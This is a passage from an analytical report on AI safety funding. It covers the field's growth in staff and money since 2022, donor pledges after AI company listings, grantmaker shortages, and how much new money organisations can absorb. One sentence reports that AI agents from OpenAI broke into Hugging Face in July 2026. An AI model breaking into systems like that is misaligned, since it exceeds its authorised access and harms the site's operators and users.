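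The size of the effect depends mainly on the assumed productivity of safety research. Gan set this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, in which case the front-loaded plan leaves a risk of 51%. The plan leaves 58% if the pause would reduce the risk only to 50%, and 43% if the pause would reduce it to 30%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the AI surpasses human experts. If the danger continues at full strength afterwards, giving safety a constant 14.5% leaves the risk above 99%. The model represents rival companies only through the one-year limit on delay.

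In the model, capability research is a better source of extra safety compute than customers are if research uses more than about 64% of compute, because slowing it gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, its research share may be above that. Gan concludes that a company in that position should get extra safety compute by slowing its capability work. However, the accounts combine compute for research with compute for free users, so Anthropic's true research share could be lower.

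These are decisions for a company or a regulator. At Anthropic's spending in early 2026, moving ten percentage points of compute to safety would have cost nearly $900 million in six months, far more than most donors could pay. For a donor, the more useful part of the paper is a test of whether the amount of safety compute matters or only its share. In the main version, only the share matters, so researchers learn no more per month from 5% of a huge cluster than from 5% of a small one. In another version, learning also grows with the amount of compute, while the underlying dangers stay the same. This lowers the risk with no change in policy from 75% to 59%, and the risk with a constant 14.5% safety share from 58% to 35%. At that constant share, the change in assumption lowers the risk by 23 percentage points, more than the 17 points that the extra safety compute achieves in the main version.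 Finding out which version is closer to the truth would require measurements of how much a given amount of safety work reduces danger, and no company has published any.

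## How much has AI safety grown since 2023, and is it less neglected?

AI safety had between 1.6 and 2.75 times as many workers in 2025 as in 2022, depending on how one counts, and its yearly funding has probably grown at least fivefold. The field is therefore less neglected in absolute terms than before 2023. But this growth alone doesn't show how much good another dollar would do, because the problems, the tools and the other funders have also changed.

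### People

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, up from about 400 in his 2022 count. For the 2025 figure, he listed every organisation he could find, looked at each one's website, and guessed how many of its staff worked on safety.

| Year | Technical research | Policy and advocacy | Total | What the figure counts | Source |
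|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 | Full-time workers, estimated at the time | McAleese's 2022 count |
| 2022, recalculated | about 400 | about 300 | about 700 | Present staff of listed organisations that already existed in 2022 | Calculated from McAleese's 2025 list |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 | Full-time workers at more than 110 organisations | McAleese's 2025 list |

Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year. McAleese fitted much lower growth rates to the longer record, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. A likely reason is that the 2025 list is more complete. The policy and advocacy groups on it that already existed in 2022 now employ about 290 people, nearly three times the 2022 estimate for all such work. Some of those groups have grown, but the 2022 count probably missed others.

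The middle row of the table uses the same list for both years, which makes the total grow by a factor of only 1.6. The true factor is probably higher, around two, because this method counts every organisation as having had as many staff in 2022 as it has now. Anthropic, for example, had fewer than 200 employees in total at the start of 2023.

Readers found errors in both directions. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. An academic expected undercounting to be the larger problem, because many university researchers work on safety without belonging to an AI safety organisation. Chinese institutes are also largely missing. These omissions make the field look smaller than it is, but they distort its measured growth rate only if the missing groups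 grew at a different rate from the rest.

The counts for company teams are the most doubtful. McAleese counted 40 people at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, but accepted that these numbers might be too low. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by November 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If only 3% of them worked on safety, that would be about 160 people.

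Government staff are easier to count, and nearly all of them are new. The list includes 75 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American centre. Together they make up an eighth of the field, and none of the three bodies existed before 2023.

Much of the growth came early. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, which summarises more than 25 conversations from around February 2024, mostly with senior people in the field, already reports a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety. Some were newcomers drawn by the attention AI was getting, but others had moved from neighbouring causes. For example, the think tank Rethink Priorities had started an AI policy group. Such moves make AI safety more crowded and the causes people left more neglected.

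At McAleese's fitted rates, the field would have reached about 1,400 people by September 2026.

### Money already spent

Estimates of spending vary even more in what they cover. The Centre for Effective Altruism put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours estimated that people in effective altruism spent about $40 million on it in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10–50 million for 2020 in *The Precipice*. McAleese later added the main funders' grants to rough figures for companies, universities and individuals.

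| Year | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | Worldwide spending on AI safety | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Spending by people in effective altruism | 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending on reducing risks from AI | Ord |
| 2022 | about $85 million | Grants by Open Philanthropy and two smaller funds | McAleese |
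| 2022 | about $32 million | Grants by the FTX Future Fund up to August | McAleese |
| 2023 | about $45 million | Company safety teams, universities and other donors | McAleese |
| Latest estimate | $700 million to $1.25 billion | Yearly safety spending, with an uncertain boundary | *Safety Spending at Scale* |

The FTX Future Fund closed in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and it may never have paid some of those grants. Excluding the fund, AI safety received roughly $130 million a year in 2022 and 2023. The latest estimate, from a machine-assisted wiki, is five to ten times as much. That multiple is rough, both because of its source and because nobody has applied the same definition to both periods.

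Grants and spending can also differ a lot in a single year. Open Philanthropy's $43 million of technical safety grants in 2017 was nearly five times the figure for the whole field's spending that year, probably because a grant counts in full when the funder makes it, while the recipient may spend it over several years. In 2021, for instance, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, $11 million to last five years.

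The same caution applies to the largest recent grant. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $160 million for alignment research to Resolution, a nonprofit that had started the month before. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant is more than twice what the funder gave to the entire field in 2022. But according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is firm. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. If the firm part lasts three years, it adds $36 million a year.

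Other grants have grown too. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). The British government launched the Alignment Project, a fund with over £15 million, in July 2025. UK AISI, the institute that runs it, has since announced 60 grants and a total of £27 million.

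Adding these sums together would count some money twice. Coefficient Giving helps fund FAR.AI, so some of the same dollars appear in both organizations' totals. Anthropic is one of the backers of the Alignment Project, so a total that included both company and government spending could also double-count its contribution.

Coefficient Giving's overall growth is also a poor measure of its growth in AI safety. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up more than 50%. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that by September 2026 it was on track for $2 billion that year. Up to half of that could be the $1 billion it has allocated to GiveWell's recommendations in global health.

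Companies may account for more of the increase than philanthropists do. McAleese estimated that the safety teams at four companies cost $32 million in 2023, with a range of $19–54 million, by multiplying the number of staff by their pay and doubling the result to cover other expenses. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's safety research used very roughly $400 million of computing power, by the calculation in the previous section. At that rate, Anthropic alone would reach the wiki's range for the whole field within a year. The 2023 and 2026 figures measure different things, since doubling staff pay leaves little room for large experiments. Even so, a count that leaves out companies now misses a large part of the spending.

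### Money promised

Some sums in recent headlines are a hundred times larger, but they are shares that people have promised to give away, and most of the money isn't committed to a particular cause.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund.

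That fund may do little for AI safety directly. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety and interpretability research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. Anthropic named AI's effects on jobs as one possibility and ruled out lobbying and political donations. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion. The foundation works on AI safety, which it calls "AI resilience", but also on other subjects, such as using AI to prevent and treat disease.

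The $40 billion a year that Berger cited in his interview with Smith covers every cause the new donors might choose. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of this each year, they would give about $37 billion. Berger compared that to four or five Gates Foundations and noted that it was still less than 10% of American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that it is a projection and that nobody has committed to it.

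We can only guess how much of this money would reach AI safety. Up to 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent about 12% of its money on the field. If the new donors did the same, AI safety would receive nearly $5 billion a year, about four times the highest current estimate of the field's funding. If they gave it 1%, it would receive $400 million a year, still about three times what the field had in 2022 and 2023.

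The money will also take time to arrive. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the benefit fund was still a plan in November. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, expects AI donors to act more urgently than earlier donors, but finds that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

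A fall in share prices would shrink these promises. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a set of notes for a meeting of people who work on AI safety strategy, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. After such a fall, the founders' $112 billion would be worth about $22 billion. Chen suspects that established funders such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Diversifying would protect the field's budget, though another commenter suggested that money for safety might be worth less if AI had stalled. That is reasonable if a crash means slower progress, but a crash could also leave companies with dangerous models that they can no longer afford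 to make safe.

For now, the promises matter mainly because they change what people expect. A donor who expects billions to arrive in time should value an ordinary research grant less. Work that has to happen before the money arrives, such as training people to spend it, loses less of its value.

### Uneven growth

The totals don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The next table sorts part of McAleese's list by category. It leaves out organisations that had closed by 2025 and a large mixed category of technical research.

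| Category | Staff in 2025 at organisations that existed in 2022 | Staff in 2025 at newer organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 112 | 111 | 223 |
| Interpretability | 57 | 65 | 122 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 62 | 20 | 82 |
| Advocacy | 33 | 46 | 79 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| AI security | 3 | 18 | 21 |
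| Agent foundations | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Each organisation has only one category on each of McAleese's two lists, which exaggerates some of the contrasts. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability researchers, for example, although many do other things. But the main differences are too large for the sorting to explain. Every organisation in the testing category began in 2023, and half the people in that category work for the British government. Agent foundations had about 17 people at organisations that existed in 2022, and had 8 after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped its technical work and turned to advocacy.

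A single grant can now change how crowded a smaller area of AI safety is. McAleese's list had 12 people in agent foundations and theoretical research combined. Resolution plans to do theory alongside experiments, and its $108 million in firm funding would pay for 12 people at $600,000 a year each for fifteen years. Alignment theory was neglected in 2025, but by the end of 2026 it had one of the best-funded nonprofits in the field, though the money had hardly had time to produce any research.

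Political spending, which neither of the earlier tables covers, has grown from almost nothing. In 2025, opponents of AI regulation started Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may raise unlimited sums), with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI founder. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, write that a year later it reported no new donations for a whole quarter, while committees in favour of AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. Curi (2026) reported the same change in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Donors to safety-minded candidates therefore face a much more crowded field than two years ago, while donors to agent foundations research may find fewer people working on it than before.

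### The case that the field is well funded

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and critic of the AI safety movement, has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Fortune (2025) reports that she traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, who had together given more than $1 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research to argue that these donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI.

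Weiss-Blatt's later map of the field's funding reaches $2.9 billion. This total combines past donations with projected ones, so it is neither a yearly budget nor a record of past spending. Even the earlier figure is a total over many years. If donors gave $1 billion over a decade, the average would be $100 million a year, which is compatible with McAleese's much smaller numbers.

The critics are right that AI safety funding comes from few people and pays for political influence as well as research. This concentration is a good reason to ask whose views the field represents, and it makes the field vulnerable if one donor leaves, but a donor can't infer from it whether the marginal return is low. Sacks's claim about public opinion would also need evidence that the funded groups changed people's minds. A list of grants isn't enough, since people may distrust AI because of their own experience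 with it.

### The case that it is still neglected

Coefficient Giving takes the opposite view. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Berger told Smith that outside groups such as Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy, and that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Resolution adds that nonprofits have long had far less capital than the companies whose work they try to make safe.

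Both organisations have an interest in this conclusion, one as the field's largest funder and the other as a recipient looking for more donors. Their claims are still plausible, because a field can have plenty of money while nobody works on a particular problem, and the uneven growth above suggests that this happens. Resolution's comparison with companies is weaker support because, as the previous section showed, a large gap between safety and capabilities spending doesn't by itself raise the marginal return on safety work.

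Others compare AI safety with work on climate change. Britain alone had an estimated 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023, over 600 times the number of AI safety workers worldwide in 2025. But green jobs include installing insulation and running wind farms, where each extra worker does about as much as the last. A research field may run out of good projects at a much smaller size.

Much of the disagreement is about what "neglected" means. Weiss-Blatt looks at how much money the field has, while Coefficient Giving means that important work remains undone. Both can be right, but neither claim is an estimate of how much the next grant will achieve.

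### What growth alone would do to the marginal return

If the marginal return is proportional to x^(−η), where x is the amount of resources and η measures how quickly returns diminish, we can calculate the effect of growth in resources alone. The figures below give the resulting marginal return as a percentage of its level in 2022 (or, for money, in 2022 and 2023).

| Measure of resources | Growth | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
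|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly staff, McAleese's two estimates | 2.75 times | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| Yearly staff, same list for both years | 1.6 times | 79% | 63% | 39% |
| Accumulated work | 2 times | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Yearly money, low estimate | 5 times | 45% | 20% | 4% |

The third row shows the total work done so far, which matters more than yearly effort when results are permanent. If staff had grown by 21% a year to reach 400 in 2022, they would have done about 2,100 person-years of work by then. They would have done about the same amount again over the next three years, as their number grew from 400 to 1,100. So even on the higher estimate of staff growth, total work only roughly doubled.

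Money grew faster than staff, so spending per worker rose. Some of the increase pays for computing power for experiments on large models, and some goes to higher salaries. (Resolution says it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer.) Budgets also grew far more than the number of scientists during the NIH doubling. The rows for staff and accumulated work are probably more informative for a donor who funds research positions, while the row for money is more relevant to someone who expects to pay for computing power as well.

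Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return is now between a fifth and two thirds of its former level by these measures. Funders and modellers have mostly chosen exponents at or below 1 for research, which suggests a smaller fall. An η of 2 would mean the field was approaching a ceiling on what it can achieve, and nothing in its recent history suggests that.

### What else has changed

Several other changes since 2022 affect how much good an extra researcher can do.

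Researchers can now study the kind of system they worry about. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and another outside organisation to analyse what had happened. Nobody could have done this work in 2022, because no agents were capable of such a break-in. Problems have also become better defined. Someone who joins a testing team today can start from existing tests, whereas the first testers had to decide what to measure. Both changes raise the marginal return on safety work, most of all in the areas that have grown fastest.

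AI also does part of the research, so staff counts understate the effort now going into the field. Resolution bases its plans on this, arguing that the best models have only recently become able to make real progress on theory. If AI makes each researcher more productive, a new recruit achieves more, but the 1,100 people already in the field will also use up the remaining opportunities sooner. The marginal return could therefore rise or fall.

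Public attention has made it easier to recruit staff and get meetings with legislators. It has also attracted organised opposition, as the money behind Leading the Future shows. The studies mentioned earlier found that lobbying works better on issues the public ignores. If that is true of AI safety, an extra dollar of advocacy may buy less influence over any one decision than it did in 2022, although there are now many more decisions to influence.

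The sooner very powerful AI arrives, the less safety work can be done beforehand. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with existential risk gave a median estimate of 2033 for the year by which there is a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work, will exist. If the field keeps 1,100 workers from 2025 onwards, it will have done about 13,000 person-years of work by 2033 and about 32,000 by 2050. Under the logarithmic law, an extra person-year is then worth about 2.4 times as much to someone who expects the deadline in 2033 as to someone who expects it in 2050. This holds only for work that can be finished in time, so a doctoral programme that takes six years to produce a researcher would lose most of its value with a 2033 deadline.

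Companies have also taken on some of the work. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the six companies in the White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to have their safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the month. Most already had safety teams, and the commitments are voluntary. If the companies keep them, donors have less reason to pay for work that the companies will now fund themselves. But people outside the companies have to develop auditing methods and train auditors, so the agreement may make grants for that work more valuable. Auditing firms will also compete with nonprofits for the same few experts.

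Nobody has measured how much these changes have affected the returns to safety work. If returns are logarithmic, doubling the accumulated work halves the marginal return unless the good done by a given proportional increase in work has also doubled. Such a doubling seems plausible for testing and interpretability, where researchers now have far better models to study. It seems less plausible for the field as a whole, since some safety work, such as writing policy proposals, depends much less on new tools. The marginal return on a typical AI safety grant has therefore probably fallen since 2022, though by less than the 64% that McAleese's two estimates imply under logarithmic returns.

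The fall in neglectedness matters less for comparing AI safety with other causes than for deciding how many more resources to give it. On 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference, 2.75-fold growth lowers the neglectedness score by 0.9 points, and fivefold growth in funding lowers it by 1.4. Both drops are well below the three-point gap that 80,000 Hours treats as a close call. Someone who favoured AI safety over another cause by a factor of a hundred in 2022 has little reason to change their mind because of this growth, but someone who favoured it by a factor of two should compare them again.

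## How much more money can AI safety organisations use well?

AI safety organisations can use more money than they have, but funders plan to increase their giving much faster than the field has been adding people. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated survey by a platform that funds AI safety projects, covers eight funders that together gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.4 billion in 2026. Five newer funders bring the 2026 total to about $1.85 billion. Some of these sums are only targets, some include money for other causes, and a small amount is counted twice because some funders give to each other.

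A field's absorptive capacity is the rate at which it can turn new money into good work. The growth rates in the previous section imply that AI safety has about 1,400 workers. If each costs $500,000 a year including equipment, $1.85 billion would pay for 3,700 workers for a year. The field would take about three years to reach that size if it grew by 40% a year, and about five years at 21%. Grants can also pay for campaigns, buildings and several years of work at once, which narrows the gap between this sum and what the field can absorb. But companies and governments already employ many of the 1,400, and grants don't pay for them, which widens the gap.

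### Money and people

A field can have plenty of money and too few people, or the reverse. In the square-root model mentioned earlier,

work done = √(money × people)

The value of another person is then proportional to √(money ÷ people), and the value of another dollar is proportional to √(people ÷ money). The last row of the table uses the previous section's estimates of how much AI safety has grown since 2022.

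| Change | Work done | Value of another person | Value of another dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the money | 2 times | 2 times | 0.5 times |
| Four times the people | 2 times | 0.5 times | 2 times |
| Four times both | 4 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 5 times the money, 2.75 times the people | 3.7 times | 1.35 times | 0.74 times |

These figures measure the amount of work. If the good done grows only with the logarithm of that work, the value of a person and the value of a dollar have both fallen since 2022. On either assumption, a person has become about 1.8 times as valuable relative to a dollar.

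In the model, money can replace people fairly easily. Suppose instead that every project needs one researcher and $500,000 a year. Ten researchers can then use $5 million, and more money has no effect until another researcher joins. Most fields are somewhere between these two cases, depending on whether money can buy anything useful besides the time of the same few people.

The balance between funding and people can also change quickly. In 2021 Ben Todd argued that effective altruism as a whole had a surplus of funding, because committed money had grown much faster than the number of people who could use it. The FTX Future Fund then added to the surplus, and some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects. When the fund collapsed in late 2022, the field went back to roughly its old budget but had more people asking for grants, so money became scarcer than people.

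### From a proposal to finished work

Some proposals arrive as applications, while others start with a grantmaker who notices a gap, designs a project to fill it and looks for someone to run it. The grantmaker then assesses the plan, talks to people who have worked with the applicants, consults experts and decides whether to attach conditions. Once senior colleagues approve the grant, the organisation has to hire and manage staff, and researchers may need computing power for experiments. A shortage at any of these steps can leave money idle or lead to bad work.

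Funders most often complain about a shortage of grantmakers. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) gives a quick, low-confidence estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. Each would have to direct $31–62 million to spend the whole 2026 total. While working at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, Hazell regularly saw proposals that probably met its standard wait too long or fail because nobody had time to study them.

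80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) reports that other major funders have the same problem and that the field will need dozens more grantmakers. It describes two researchers who were leaving a large AI company and had other job offers. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who described the case said a slower decision would probably have lost them. Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the article's author, so the article isn't independent support for Coefficient Giving's view.

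Experienced managers are scarce too. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that his team has hired people straight out of university who did well, but can take on only as many as its senior staff can supervise. Research organisations have a similar limit, because new researchers take up some of experienced researchers' time before contributing much.

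Founders are also scarce. Muehlhauser listed projects that his team wanted to fund but had received no good applications for, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised auditors. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders of such projects from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand.

Computing power is easier to buy than experience, and some companies donate it. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing power over five years to British researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than most of the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. But donated computing power helps only researchers who have experiments ready to run, and it can't be used to pay their salaries.

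### Would more grantmakers help?

Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he thought, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Hiring the grantmaker is worth less than the full amount they direct, because the money would otherwise be delayed rather than lost. If a dollar granted next year does 80% as much good as one granted now, granting $30 million a year earlier is worth as much as an extra $6 million now. The benefit is greater if the backlog of ungranted money keeps growing, because some of it may then arrive too late to matter.

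The same calculation helps with a complaint from several readers of Muehlhauser's post, who asked why Coefficient Giving didn't simply hire the next best candidates when more than 1,500 people had applied for the roles. If a new hire's grants do 90% as much good per dollar as typical grants, the gain from spending $30 million now instead of next year falls to $3 million. If they do only half as much good, it is better to wait a year for a stronger grantmaker. A high hiring standard can therefore make sense even while money goes unspent. But someone who believes that powerful AI will arrive within a few years should expect the money to do much less good if it is spent later, and so should accept a lower standard.

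One reader, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He divided about 1,400 AI safety workers by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 each, which seemed to him a light load, especially since many of the workers don't depend on grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that much of the job is bringing new people into the field, so the number already there is a poor guide to their workload. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel, who works on its technical team, similarly objects to the idea that grantmakers matter only for marginal decisions. He spends most of his time trying to get researchers to submit better proposals.

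The technical team's growth is better evidence than the ratio. The team grew from one grant investigator to three in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team judged that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same, whereas under logarithmic returns the marginal return would have fallen by more than two thirds. This suggests that the team had been short of staff rather than good projects. But the team was judging its own choices, and most of the new projects had hardly begun.

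How many grantmakers a funder needs also depends on its methods. The next table uses Manifund's estimates.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | AI safety staff | Giving per staff member | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | $13 million | Mainly its own research |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | $11 million | Its own research, mostly as advice to donors |
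| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 | $8 million | Its own research |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 10 | $6 million | Twelve part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 2 | $23 million | Fifteen part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | 1 | $40 million | Quick grants for urgent gaps |
| Manifund | $8 million | 2 | $4 million | Public proposals and independent grantmakers |

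Giving per staff member varies tenfold, and part-time evaluators allow a very small organisation to distribute tens of millions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million, but recommended $63 million. The fund's chief executive acknowledged confusion and delays in that round, and some projects the evaluators had recommended received nothing. Part-time evaluators also mostly choose among applications, whereas Muehlhauser wants more staff mainly to develop strategy and recruit founders, work that takes far more time per dollar.

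The case for more grantmakers therefore depends largely on whether funders can create good organisations that nobody has proposed. Aaron Scher, another reader, considered this the main question and had seen little evidence on it. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, but Hazell says that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders cannot compare them with the failures. In mid-October 2026, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles and directed potential founders to Project Tailwind. It may have just finished a round of hiring, but a shortage of founders could also now limit it more than a shortage of grantmakers.

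### Where money is still short

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, questioned how money could go unspent when good organisations wanted more. He gave Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as quick examples of organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why good organisations might still have funding gaps. They may want donors other than Coefficient Giving, but other donors' money is harder to get. They may only recently have become able to use more money, or they may be waiting for a grantmaker to review them. Or extra money may do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires. This last reason matters most for interpreting Alexander's list, because his standard was only that the extra money would do more good than harm.

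Spending these sums would also require a lot of hiring. At $300,000 per employee, $50 million a year would pay for about 167 people, or 12% of the present field. If the five organisations recruited them from other safety groups, part of the money would only move existing work between organisations.

Some work is short of money because its natural funders can't or won't pay for it. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed that the AI safety grants it recommended to outside donors were typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its main partner. Individual donors have more freedom than Good Ventures, which, as a private foundation, can't fund political campaigns and faces tight limits on supporting lobbying. Good Ventures had also stopped funding several other kinds of work, including many right-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds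 could be conscious.

Under logarithmic returns, the claim implies that these recipients should have 2 to 5 times their current funding. An organisation with $2 million could receive another $2 million to $8 million before its marginal return fell to Good Ventures' level. Coefficient Giving has a reason to be optimistic, since it wants outside donors to follow its advice. But it is also admitting that its main partner's marginal grants are much less effective, and a funder is unlikely to invent that to look good.

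The gap has probably narrowed since then. By Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient Giving gave about $157 million in 2025 and expected to give about $850 million in 2026. If funding for all the overlooked work grew at that rate, even a fivefold advantage would disappear. Funding for some of it will probably grow less, because $250 million of the 2026 total is expected to come from the OpenAI Foundation, which may have little interest in funding campaigns to restrict OpenAI. Donors who want to fund such campaigns may still find unusually good opportunities.

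Small projects also lack funding. A new programme called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in July 2026. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so 58 endorsed projects received nothing from it. Funding those projects at the same average size would have cost about $1.8 million, a tiny fraction of the field's yearly budget. The programme was limited by its budget, not by a lack of people to evaluate proposals or carry them out.

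### What can go wrong when money arrives quickly

Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, noted in the talk *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) that nonprofits spend about $10 billion a year on climate change. A charitable field can therefore spend more than five times the amount that AI safety funders expected for 2026, but this doesn't show how quickly a field can grow to that size. Biomedical research suffered when the NIH's budget doubled in five years, even though it started with far more trained people and a much older system for choosing projects than AI safety has.

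People who expect a similar rush into AI safety worry first about how funders will choose grants. Busy funders may back a project because others already have, leaving a few fashionable groups with too much money and unusual ones with none. They may prefer polished proposals from familiar kinds of organisation. The best researchers may spend their time meeting donors instead of doing research. And if funders feel they must spend quickly, they may approve grants they would otherwise reject, without recording why or checking the results later.

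Poor feedback makes these mistakes harder to correct. Malaria funders can see whether cases fall, but no one can easily tell whether a policy paper made a catastrophe less likely. Critics argue that AI safety funders also rely too much on informal judgement and should score applications against published criteria, as many public agencies do. Scoring would require funders to state what they are looking for and would make their decisions easier to review, though it couldn't measure a paper's effect on the world.

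Funders can reduce the burden on applicants by sharing applications. Lightcone Commons imports them from three other programmes, so one proposal can reach many donors. Funders can also make large grants conditional on progress, as Coefficient Giving did with part of its grant to Resolution. This lets them find out how much money the group can use well before paying the full amount.

Donors who made their money from AI may also favour some kinds of safety work over others. Anthropic employees who become donors may support technical research more readily than campaigns to halt AI development, partly because they believe in the research and partly because a halt would hurt the company they own shares in. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI companies, they normally give the shares to a malaria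 charity so that their funding of AI policy doesn't depend on the value of those companies.

The AI safety field's largest current donor and many of the donors it hopes for depend partly on Anthropic for their wealth. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested early in Anthropic and that his stake could be worth billions.

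This is the background to Chen's question about how the field would cope if AI companies lost 80% of their value. Suppose an organisation with 50 employees gets 70% of its budget from people whose wealth is in AI shares, and their gifts also fall by 80%. It loses 56% of its budget and can keep only 22 employees. It would need savings of more than half a year's spending to keep everyone for another year. A donor who expects a crash might therefore do more good by funding reserves than by funding more staff.

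Reserves matter less if the fall comes from a slowdown in AI progress, but Chen also gave the example of a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI. The field would then lose much of its money while the danger remained, so reserves would be far more valuable.

### Can money buy research labour?

AI agents might relieve the shortage of people by letting funders buy research directly. Resolution is a large bet on this and has built its plans around automated research. If this approach works, money could replace people more easily than in the square-root model. Suppose the work done grows with money to the power 0.8 and people to the power 0.2. Quadrupling the money then triples the work instead of doubling it, and the value of another dollar falls by about a quarter instead of half.

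The need for human judgement limits how much AI can increase research output. If choosing questions and checking results takes 20% of a researcher's time on a project, and AI takes over everything else, each researcher can complete at most five times as many projects, however much computing power they have. To exceed that limit, people would have to let AI do some of the checking too, which is risky when the research is meant to find out whether AI can be trusted.

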